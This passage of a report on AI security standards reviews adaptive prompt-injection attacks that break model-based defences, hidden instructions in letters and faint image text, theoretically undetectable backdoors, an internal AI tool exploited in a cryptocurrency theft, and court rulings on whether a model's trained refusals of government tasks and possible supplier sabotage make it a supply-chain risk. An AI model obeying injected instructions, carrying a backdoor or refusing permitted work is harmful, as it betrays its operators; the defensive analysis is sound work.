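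Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every case. If a standard had prescribed this search as its test, the test would have missed almost a third of the cases that people broke.

The attackers in these tests could keep refining their attempts, often with feedback from the defence, and had plenty of computing power. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see how it reacts, so the figures do not mean that 96% of malicious emails would get through. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken at all, and deliberately did not study how much effort it took. Key length measures that effort for encryption, but even this careful study provides no equivalent unit for machine learning defences. The researchers conclude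 that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

Later work supports the finding but not the exact numbers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) reported on several defences, including three from the earlier study: the most resistant detector, the hidden check and the specially trained model. All had low attack success rates on fixed tests and rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack, compared with 71% to 96% in the earlier study. The June study used a small model and ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen for being vulnerable, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. An auditor who had to enter one figure for the specially trained model could justify anything from 2% to 96%.

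Controls outside the model have worked better than the model's own defences in at least one trial. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. None of 15,000 attacks got past a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked each answer before the user received it.

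This is encouraging, but the testers had planted the secrets themselves. A program can search for a known password much more easily than it can work out which sentences in a company's mail are confidential. It is also unclear how well other outside controls, such as fixed rules on which actions an agent may take, resist attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes testing such controls against attackers who know the rules, and treats the outcome of a strong attack by them as unknown.

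Some researchers have become more cautious about what they claim. The developers tested *RAISED* (October 2026), a defence, with an adaptive attack tool that made no progress in most set-ups. They did not count this as a success, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor, and they limited their claim to fixed attacks. A month later, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reported that measured robustness fell as the attacking model became stronger. A robustness score would therefore need to be reported with the attacker used, and it could go out of date whenever a stronger model came out.

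### What theory rules out

A standard is unlikely to get around these problems by accepting that a model can be fooled and requiring that every attack be detected. Vassilev and colleagues report several results that count against this approach. One is that detecting doctored inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the doctoring, which is the hard problem that detection was supposed to avoid.

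No method can reliably detect inputs that differ from a model's training data if the two kinds of data overlap. Malicious and ordinary emails probably overlap a great deal, since a client and a thief might both write "please send the signed contract to my new address". No detector based on a model can prevent all forbidden outputs, either. For poisoning, researchers have described backdoors that are undetectable in principle. If these prove practical, a company that buys a model could not confirm by inspection that it has no backdoor.

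These results rule out a guarantee of zero risk, but that alone would not stop a committee from setting a limit. Encryption doesn't offer zero risk either, because an attacker could guess a 128-bit key at the first attempt, but the chance is known and extremely small. The theorem that some prompt will trigger any behaviour a model is capable of doesn't include an estimate of how long an attacker would need to find that prompt. If someone proved that it took $2^{100}$ attempts, a standard could use the figure. Theory explains why ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand" attacks cannot be absolute, but the standards lack a number more because there is no measure of the effort an attack would take.

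Mathematical proofs offer a partial exception. For some neural networks, formal methods can prove that no change to the input below a set size will alter the output. Some training methods come with similar proofs against limited amounts of poisoned data. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that both approaches were promising but needed more research before they could cover today's large models.

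A committee could base a numerical requirement on such proofs, for example that an image classifier must give the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than 1%. But the proof would cover only changes within that limit, and the phishers who cropped and blurred their images made much larger ones. For text, it is hard even to define a small change, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

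Vassilev and colleagues argue that tests before deployment can still close off many routes of attack and make attacks take more effort than some attackers are willing or able to spend. They add that organisations may also need other measures if they trust a model with important decisions.

### Four years to write one standard

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began on 15 September 2022, according to DIN's catalogue entry *Cybersecurity* (2025). ChatGPT was released about eleven weeks later. A public draft of the standard came out in April 2025 and the finished version in October 2026. During those four years, companies went from trying out chatbots to letting agents send mail and change records. *AI security standard 27090*, an ISO27001security commentary written shortly before the standard was published, says that ISO standards usually take three years or more, while AI risks and controls change daily.

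A pass mark in the April 2025 draft would probably have relied on the kind of fixed test that Nasr and colleagues discredited six months later.

But slowness alone cannot explain why the standards set no required level of security, because encryption standards are also slow to change and they do set one. NIST published a draft of its revised rules on moving to stronger algorithms and keys in October 2024 and was still reviewing the final version in 2026. Delays usually do less harm in encryption, because an estimate of key strength tends to hold for years.

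A committee could also keep the details that change quickly out of the standard itself. The standard might require, say, 200 hours of attack by independent testers who know the defences, and refer them to a catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS for current techniques. An auditor could check that this minimum amount of testing was done, but the standard still wouldn't set a minimum level of robustness, so the company would have to decide whether the weaknesses the testers found were acceptable. EN 304 223 requires testing but doesn't specify how much.

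### An attempt to score three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports 136 "security concerns" in three frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (78), a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (30), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI (28). A concern is any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written.

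Five researchers read the frameworks line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two, so the worst possible score was 20. The average scores ranged from 9.2 to 10.5. The scores are opinions about what might go wrong, and the researchers did not compare them with actual breaches. Four outside experts checked only some of the concerns, mainly the most serious, in surveys that took about an hour each.

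The readers largely agreed on what counted as a concern, and some of the concerns are convincing. For example, they object that the NIST framework doesn't define "acceptable limits", so two organisations could interpret the term very differently. The newer standards leave the same gap.

The summary scores are much less reliable. One is supposed to show how strongly root causes, such as vague wording or missing instructions, contribute to the risk. It divides the risk score of each category, $R_c$, by the total, $R$, and the study then compares the frameworks by their averages. But shares of a total always add up to 1, so with $k$ categories the average is

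$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{R_c}{R} = \frac{1}{k}$$

whatever the framework contains. The NIST framework and the UK toolkit had concerns in four categories and scored 0.25. ALTAI had concerns in three and scored 0.33, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater weakness.

A second score, for exposure to attack, multiplies each category's share of the concerns by its share of the risk and adds up the results. The score mostly measures how concentrated the concerns are. ALTAI has the worst score, 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns fall into one category. A framework with a single trivial flaw would score 1, the worst possible result.

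The researchers define a third score, the "compliance-security gap", as the share of all concerns that they rated high or extremely high. They report gaps of 80% for the UK toolkit, 75% for ALTAI and 69% for the NIST framework, but their counts give 63%, 61% and 63%, so the three barely differ. Their discussion gives another figure for NIST, 56%, and one table swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

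The study also provides little evidence about security standards. As the researchers acknowledge, the UK toolkit and ALTAI were meant to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI, and security is a side issue in all three frameworks. Some of the incidents used to illustrate the dangers happened before the frameworks existed. For example, the study uses the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay to illustrate a flaw in a toolkit from 2020. The list of concerns is useful to anyone revising these documents, but the scores should not be used to rank them.

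### Whether AI needs its own security standards

Specialists have disagreed about whether AI needs separate security standards. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argued that AI is essentially software. General standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security and ISO 9001 on managing quality, could therefore reduce many of the risks if someone explained how to apply them. For example, they said that quality standards already deal with the manipulation of data, so guidance could point out that poisoning is one form of it.

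NIST has taken a similar approach with its overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of controls. Nearly all the changes in its first sample were to explanations.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* takes the opposing view that an organisation can comply with general standards and frameworks and still be open to attacks on its models. It warns that compliance can create a false sense of security.

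Poisoning tests the first view, because the general standard covers some poisoning attacks but needs more than a note of explanation for others. If a dishonest employee changes records in a training database, ordinary access rights and integrity checks may well prevent or reveal it. But if an attacker puts false information on a public website and a developer later collects it, the file will pass every integrity check because nobody has altered it since. The spam campaign against Gmail similarly used real emails that the filter was supposed to learn from.

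The evidence from prompt injection is also mixed. The most effective remedies for the mail assistant are conventional, such as narrow access rights and a filter in ordinary code, which supports the ENISA report. But security staff have to know where to put them. A company that followed general guidance might scan incoming mail for viruses and dangerous links and never consider that plain text could act as a command. It would then have no reason to restrict the assistant's access when the assistant reads mail from strangers.

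Bezombes and colleagues acknowledged that existing standards seemed to lack measures of robustness, that research results were often not comparable, and that some of the technology was too immature to standardise. They added that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 applies to an organisation, whereas choosing the right protection requires an analysis of the particular system. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate for its security management even if nobody had closely examined the mail assistant.

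The second view has a weakness too. Compliant organisations remain open to attacks on their models, but so would an organisation that met every requirement in EN 304 223. Conventional standards have similar gaps. An earlier audit, whose method *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* adapts, found 148 issues in three general standards for digital security. Showing that AI-specific standards help would require comparing breaches at organisations that follow them with breaches at similar organisations that rely on general ones. Neither side offers such a comparison, and the AI-specific standards are too new to have produced much data.

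In practice, the two approaches have moved closer together. ISO/IEC 27090 is a separate document about AI, but it has a clause on applying ordinary information security and an annex on AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090*. Adding AI-specific threat analysis and testing to conventional controls matters more than whether they appear in a separate standard or as additions to an existing one. Either way, someone must examine the particular system, because the attacks worth defending against depend largely on what the system is for, as Bezombes and colleagues observe.

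## Why security needs differ between users and organisations

A model that is secure enough for one organisation may be far too risky for another. Suppose three organisations use the same large language model. A hospital uses it to summarise patient records, a bank uses it to read the messages that accompany payments and flag likely fraud, and a studio uses it to draft advertisements. An attacker could fool the model in much the same ways in all three, but the damage would be very different.

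### The parts of a threat model

ETSI requires a threat analysis but doesn't set out a method for it. One practical approach is to look at the assets, the attackers, the access they have, the consequences of an attack, and the organisation's ability to recover. If any of these changes, the organisation's security needs change too, even if the model stays the same.

The assets are whatever an attacker could usefully steal, alter or block. The hospital has its records and the summaries that doctors act on. The studio has little worth stealing except its clients' unlaunched campaigns. But if it wins a contract with a drug company and its writers start pasting unpublished trial results into the model, it holds information that could move a share price. Letting all its freelancers share one account would then be a serious weakness.

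Who attacks an organisation depends largely on who could gain from it. Fraudsters earn money from every fraudulent payment the bank misses, so the bank can expect constant attempts by professionals. Few people have a reason to attack the studio. The hospital mainly has to worry about extortionists and about staff who look up people they know, but if it admits a famous politician, foreign intelligence services may suddenly take an interest.

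Access covers what attackers can send to the system and what they can learn from its response. Anyone with a bank account can write a payment message, and a fraudster can try different wordings on small payments to see which go through. Someone who hides an instruction in a referral letter to the hospital will probably never see the summary, which makes it much harder to adapt the attack. At the studio, writers type in their own briefs, so strangers cannot reach the model until someone asks it to search competitors' websites for ideas.

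The harm from an attack depends on whether people check the output, as well as on the model. An altered slogan embarrasses the studio if nobody notices it before it goes to print, while a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient. Doctors will probably check the summaries against the full record while the tool is new. After a year of good summaries, many will have stopped, so the same attack will do more harm.

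Recovery is partly a matter of time. A simple way to describe the total loss from an attack is

$$L = L_0 + rt$$

where $L_0$ is the immediate damage that nobody can undo, $r$ is the further loss per hour, and $t$ is the number of hours the organisation needs to recover. If a thief publishes the hospital's records, nearly all of the loss is in $L_0$, so the hospital should spend most of its money on prevention. If the bank's screening goes down, $L_0$ is small and $r$ is large, so a standby system that takes over within ten minutes may be the best investment.

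ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but only recommends that operators make sure they can restore a "known good state". Restoring a model can be harder than restoring an ordinary database. If the bank retrains the model on its own past decisions and later discovers poisoned examples, it needs old copies of both the model and the training data, and must work out when the poisoning began.

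### How the three users rank their needs

Security specialists usually sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when someone sees data they shouldn't, integrity fails when someone tampers with data or outputs, and availability fails when people can't use the system when they need it. The three users could reasonably rank them like this:

| Priority | Hospital | Bank | Studio |
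|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Integrity: a false summary can injure a patient | Integrity: a fooled model lets fraud through | Confidentiality: a leak can spoil a client's launch |
| Middle | Confidentiality: nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again | Availability: payments stall or go unscreened | Availability: deadlines are short |
| Lowest | Availability: doctors can still read the full record | Confidentiality: the model sees only payment messages | Integrity: people edit every draft |

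The hospital's ranking is the most debatable. An addiction clinic might put confidentiality first, because patients could lose their jobs over a leak and its doctors may know the patients well enough to notice a false summary. The bank ranks confidentiality last but still cannot neglect it, because payment messages can reveal medical bills or trade union membership.

Rankings can also change over time. A campaign is secret until it appears and has no value to a thief afterwards, so the studio could then delete its drafts and no longer worry about theft. A diagnosis, however, remains sensitive for the rest of the patient's life, and sometimes longer if the condition is hereditary.

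The ranking matters most when a control protects one property but weakens another. Suppose the bank screens 2 million payments a day and the model goes down for an hour. The bank must either hold the roughly 83,000 payments that arrive or let them through unscreened. If 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent and the average fraud is €2,000, letting them through costs about €17,000, which may well be less than the cost of holding them. But this assumes the outage is an accident. A gang that caused it would have thousands of fraudulent payments ready to send, so the bank needs a different rule for outages that might be deliberate.

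### Developers, operators and end users

The company that developed the shared model has to guard the weights and the training data. A thief who copies the weights gets a product that was expensive to train and can practise attacks on it without limit. An attacker who poisons the training data could affect the hospital, the bank and the studio all at once.

ETSI requires developers to provide "proportionate protections" where weights or training data could be confidential. They must keep non-public training data inside separate training and development environments. They must also release cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the model's components so that customers can check that they received what the developer released, but a hash won't reveal poisoning that happened before the release. NIST's planned overlay for developers would link its controls to an earlier profile that identifies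 the parts of a model most critical to security.

An operator mainly has to guard the systems it has connected to the model, such as a hospital's patient database or a bank's payment system. It also knows what the model is for, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not. ETSI requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need, such as when a model can process several types of input but the system uses only one. A hospital may not want its model to read images, since a scanned letter could contain an instruction too faint for a doctor to see. The original developer can't remove image input for everyone, because other customers, such as a studio, want it. In practice, the duty therefore falls on whoever adapts the model for the hospital, and ETSI counts them as a developer too.

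End users depend on both. A doctor can't inspect the weights or the database permissions, but can compare a summary with the full record and keep patient data out of private chatbot accounts. ETSI places few duties on end users, though one provision requires them, among others, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. Patients don't use the system and can do almost nothing to protect themselves.

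An organisation can also take on a new role. If the bank fine-tunes the model on ten years of its own fraud decisions, it becomes a developer as well as an operator. Customers' data will then have shaped the weights, so a stolen copy of the model or a membership inference attack could reveal something about those customers. ETSI notes that operators who change a system can also become providers under the EU AI Act.

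### Hosted models, self-hosted models and agents

With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud company runs the model and the customer sends it text. The hospital's records would leave the building, and their confidentiality would depend partly on the host's staff, storage and deletion rules. The host can also change the model, which might alter the summaries without any attack. ETSI requires operators to tell end users before updating a model, and recommends that developers help operators evaluate changes, for example by offering preview access. Hosting also has security advantages, because attackers can only send queries if the developer keeps the weights private, and a large host can probably afford more security staff than a hospital.

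Self-hosting keeps the text in-house, but the hospital then has to secure the servers and control who can copy the model. It would usually have to use a model with public weights, which may be less capable. Public weights also help attackers, who can download the same model and test attacks on it for months before they send a letter. A hospital that hosts its own model to protect confidentiality may therefore make attacks on integrity easier.

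Wherever it runs, an agent can do more damage than a model that only writes text. If a bank's model only flags payments, a successful prompt injection might get one fraudulent payment through. If it can also release held payments and raise customers' transfer limits, the same injection might empty an account. NIST describes agents as working with limited human supervision, so the bank might not notice in time.

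The bank could require a clerk to approve each action. Where an operator relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires technical measures to ensure that the oversight reduces that risk. For example, the approval screen could show the original payment message and the recipient's account, because a clerk who sees only the model's description of a payment has nothing to check it against.

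### What practitioners fear and what they have faced

The best-known studies of what organisations worry about are several years old. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Poisoning was the leading concern, perhaps because of the publicity around Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had taught to post abuse. With only 28 organisations, the study can show that these concerns existed but not how common they were.

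Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Some reported real attacks on their systems. The researchers found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced a threat. But organisations that had faced one, or expected to become a target, used more defences.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that a bank has more to fear than a studio, because the sample was small. If attackers had hit one organisation in twenty, the sample would contain about seven victims, too few to compare industries. Organisations that look for attacks are also more likely to find them, and a successful evasion can look exactly like an ordinary mistake by the model.

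A second survey, of 271 practitioners, compared the assumptions in research papers with the way companies used AI. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues report that all six of the most studied types of attack could apply in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that outsiders would rarely have. For an operator, controlling who can see the training data or the model's internals may therefore matter as much as choosing which defence to buy.

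Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from real cases in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Gradients show how to change an input to fool a model most efficiently, and computing them usually requires access to the model's weights. The researchers argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, as with the phishing pages with cropped or blurred images, and that threat models should consider the money and effort an attack requires. For example, a fraudster who can bribe a bank clerk for €500 has little reason to spend a month attacking the bank's model.

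All four studies appeared before companies commonly let language models read email and operate tools, so the studies probably understate the importance of prompt injection. The Copilot flaws had no known victims, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals try such attacks.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's first account, *Security Incident Update*, suggested that the attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a service that could submit withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that its wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers, had leaked.

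Within days, Binance described a longer operation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools before they took the money. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) adds that they spent months gaining access.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the company's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. This fits the findings of Apruzzese and colleagues, since the attackers began by deceiving people and tampering with ordinary software. Even so, an operator should include internal AI tools in its threat model, even if no customer uses them, because an assistant with access to many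 systems can be as useful to an attacker who is already inside as a senior employee's password.

The remedy depends on how attackers take control of such a tool. If they log in with an engineer's stolen credentials, the company needs better ordinary access control. If they feed the tool malicious instructions, the company needs defences against prompt injection. Narrow permissions help in both cases. The theft also shows the danger of defining assets too narrowly. Binance's keys apparently stayed secret, but attackers don't need the keys if they can submit withdrawals that the system accepts.

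Binance was unusually well equipped to recover. It suspended deposits and withdrawals, and by 30 October it and its partners had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen assets. It also rebuilt systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. By 3 November, its co-chief executive Richard Teng said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot. Binance had promised to cover all losses from an emergency fund and its own money, so this figure doesn't show how much it recovered from the thieves. A smaller exchange that lost the same amount would probably have gone bankrupt, and its customers would have borne much of the loss.

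### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In another case from 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, treated its supplier Anthropic's influence over the Claude models as the security risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

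The department mainly worried about availability and integrity. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a meeting that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to the two restrictions. A commander in combat would have good reason to worry about this arrangement even if the supplier were honest.

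Anthropic replied with unrebutted evidence about how the deployment worked. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and it cannot see the department's prompts. The model does not change by itself, and an update requires a completely new model, which cloud providers and the department test before approving it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

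On 27 August 2026, the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. The department had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after the designation, and Michael had written that they were "very close". The court also held that the department could still choose a different supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

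A month later, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the department had good reason to doubt whether the model would perform as needed. It rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had acted because of Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term, not because of the company's political views.

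The two rulings present some of the evidence differently. One refusal involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and the district court noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The court also found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to its tools being used in the disputed operation.

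The two courts also considered different laws. The district court's covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the appeals court's covers "any person" and includes the broader word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took this word to mean skilful control, without requiring a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department considers unreasonable.

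CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Both concerns are reasonable, but they involve different kinds of influence. There is little evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery. Before delivery, however, it could train the model to refuse certain tasks, and it could restrict the model's use by contract. The department could discover many refusals by testing and read the contract before signing. These restrictions are therefore easier to manage than a hidden backdoor, though a commander might still meet an unexpected refusal at a bad moment.

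The appeals court's decision stands for now. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

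A hospital that uses a hosted model is in some ways more exposed to its supplier than the Pentagon was, because the supplier can read the hospital's text, replace the model or withdraw the service. The hospital could test each new version on a fixed set of old records, negotiate a notice period for changes and keep a second supplier ready. The studio could probably switch to another model in an afternoon.

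## What protection costs in accuracy, usefulness and money

The hospital wants summaries that are accurate, cheap, hard to tamper with and safe from leaks, but it will probably have to give up some of one to get more of another. Vassilev and colleagues write in their NIST taxonomy that it may be impossible to maximise all the attributes of trustworthy AI at once. Systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to resist attacks poorly, and optimising them for resistance may make them less accurate and less fair to some groups of people. Vassilev and colleagues also mention conflicts between robustness and explainability, and between privacy and fairness. Organisations may therefore have to decide which attributes to put first, depending on the system and its use.

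*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of talk slides by the taxonomy's lead author, says more bluntly that maximising everything is "impossible" and that organisations "need to accept trade-offs". The more cautious wording seems better supported, because some of these trade-offs have become much less severe.

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the choice by plotting each possible system on a graph of accuracy against robustness. Systems on the outer edge, called the Pareto front, cannot gain in one property without losing some of the other. A system inside the edge can be improved in one property without losing any of the other. The mail assistant with access to the payroll folder was in this position, since removing the access had no downside. There is usually no mathematically best point on the edge, so the system's owner has to choose one.

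### Robustness against accuracy

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model resist evasion. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$, a measure of error, as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

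$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|c\| \le r} L\big(f_\theta(x+c),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right answer, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $c$ is the attacker's change, which may be no larger than $r$. For each training example, the developer searches for the most damaging change and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. If the search takes ten steps, each needing about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training needs about eleven times as much computation.

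It can also make the model worse on inputs that nobody has altered, because the model has to give up clues that are useful but easy to tamper with. Tsipras and colleagues showed this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), using an artificial example. One clue gives the right answer with probability $p$, and the attacker cannot reverse it. Many other clues are weak, but together they are almost always right, and a small change to each of them makes them point the wrong way. If a classifier is wrong on a share $d$ of unaltered inputs, it can be right on at most

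$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,d$$

of the attacked ones. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that gets 99% of unaltered inputs right gets at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% in both cases. In this example, giving up four points of ordinary accuracy gains at least 76 points under attack.

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues published TRADES, a training method that lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up. Its objective adds the error on unaltered inputs to a penalty for answers that change under attack. Raising the penalty's weight makes the model more robust and usually less accurate.

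RobustBench, the usual benchmark for how well image classifiers resist attack, ranks more than 120 models. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered photographs right and almost none of the attacked ones.

On the CIFAR-10 image test, the accuracy that robust classifiers lose on unaltered photographs has shrunk from about ten percentage points to almost nothing. One older model in Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 8/255 perturbation (test)*, a list of published results, scores 85.3% on unaltered photographs and 53.4% under attack. A model from 2023 on the same list scores 92.4% and 67.3%. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* includes a mixed classifier, which combines an accurate model with a robust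 one, at 95.2% and 68.1%.

Robustness has improved more slowly. The top score in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* is 71.1%, for a model from 2023, compared with 66.1% for one from 2021. The best classifier on that list still fails on nearly three photographs in ten, though these third-party lists may miss newer models.

People have little trouble recognising a photograph whose colours have changed by 3%, so a classifier that is right both with and without an attack should be possible. The remaining trade-off for photographs probably comes from today's methods. The bank's problem may be closer to the artificial example. The wording, timing and amount of a payment are useful clues to fraud, but a fraudster can alter all of them. If the bank stops relying on them, it will probably miss some fraud by people who don't disguise it.

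How much the trade-off matters also depends on how often attackers strike. An ordinary classifier gets 95% of unaltered inputs right and 0% of altered ones, while the robust 2023 model gets 92.4% and 67.3%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer errors once attackers alter more than about 3.7% of inputs. A studio that nobody attacks would make more errors with the robust model. The comparison covers only small changes to colour values.

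Two further costs are harder to quantify. Models that handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, need protection against changes to each kind and to combinations of them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make adversarial training prohibitively expensive. Mathematical proofs of robustness are also expensive. In other fields, such as avionics, the cost of formal proofs has largely confined them to uses where regulations require them.

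### Privacy against accuracy

Adversarial training does nothing to hide what was in the training data. The strongest protection against membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result of a computation. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

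$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of the parameter $\epsilon$ (epsilon) give stronger protection. The term $\delta$ allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. At $\epsilon = 0$, the record would have no influence, so the model could learn nothing from anyone's data.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. Leaving $\delta$ aside, a model with $\epsilon = 2$ can raise the attacker's confidence to at most $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%. With $\epsilon = 0.22$ the limit is 55%, and with $\epsilon = 8$ it is 99.97%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Training with a large epsilon can still help in practice, because real attacks usually do much worse than these bounds allow. But a supplier that advertises "differential privacy" without stating epsilon has told buyers very little about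 how strong its guarantee is.

Buyers should also ask what counts as one record. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a method that protects only a person's choice between two answers. A company could use it to protect its staff's ratings, but not the texts they rated.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. Normally, a step adjusts the model's weights by the average of the corrections computed from a batch of examples. In private training, the developer first caps the size of each example's correction and then adds random noise to the total. The cap stops an unusual record from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Both changes also make the model learn legitimate patterns less precisely.

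The noise matters less when the developer averages over more examples, so private training needs very large batches. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, on batches of about 518,000 text sequences, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). Google used 2,048 chips and shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make batches of this size practical. The model has an epsilon of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about 1 in 9 billion.

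VaultGemma does much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. It scores 11.2% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and 39.1% against 61.0% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The difference is small on SIQA, a test about social situations, at 46.2% against 49.3%. Google's researchers say VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

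Part of this gap comes from improvements in Gemma 3 that are unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma uses the training data and older methods of the Gemma 2 series. To test the protection, the researchers gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no case where it reproduced the continuation. Every non-private Gemma model they tested had reproduced some.

The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) rather than a person, so someone whose name appears in fifty sequences has much weaker protection. The same document could also enter the training data up to seven times.

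A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), researchers used differential privacy to fine-tune GPT-2, an old and small model, on clinical notes. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 26.6 at an epsilon of 6.37 to 33.1 at an epsilon of 0.22. The perplexity gap between training notes and unseen notes shrank to 0.1 or less. The simplest membership inference attack relies on that gap, so it would have had almost no signal to use.

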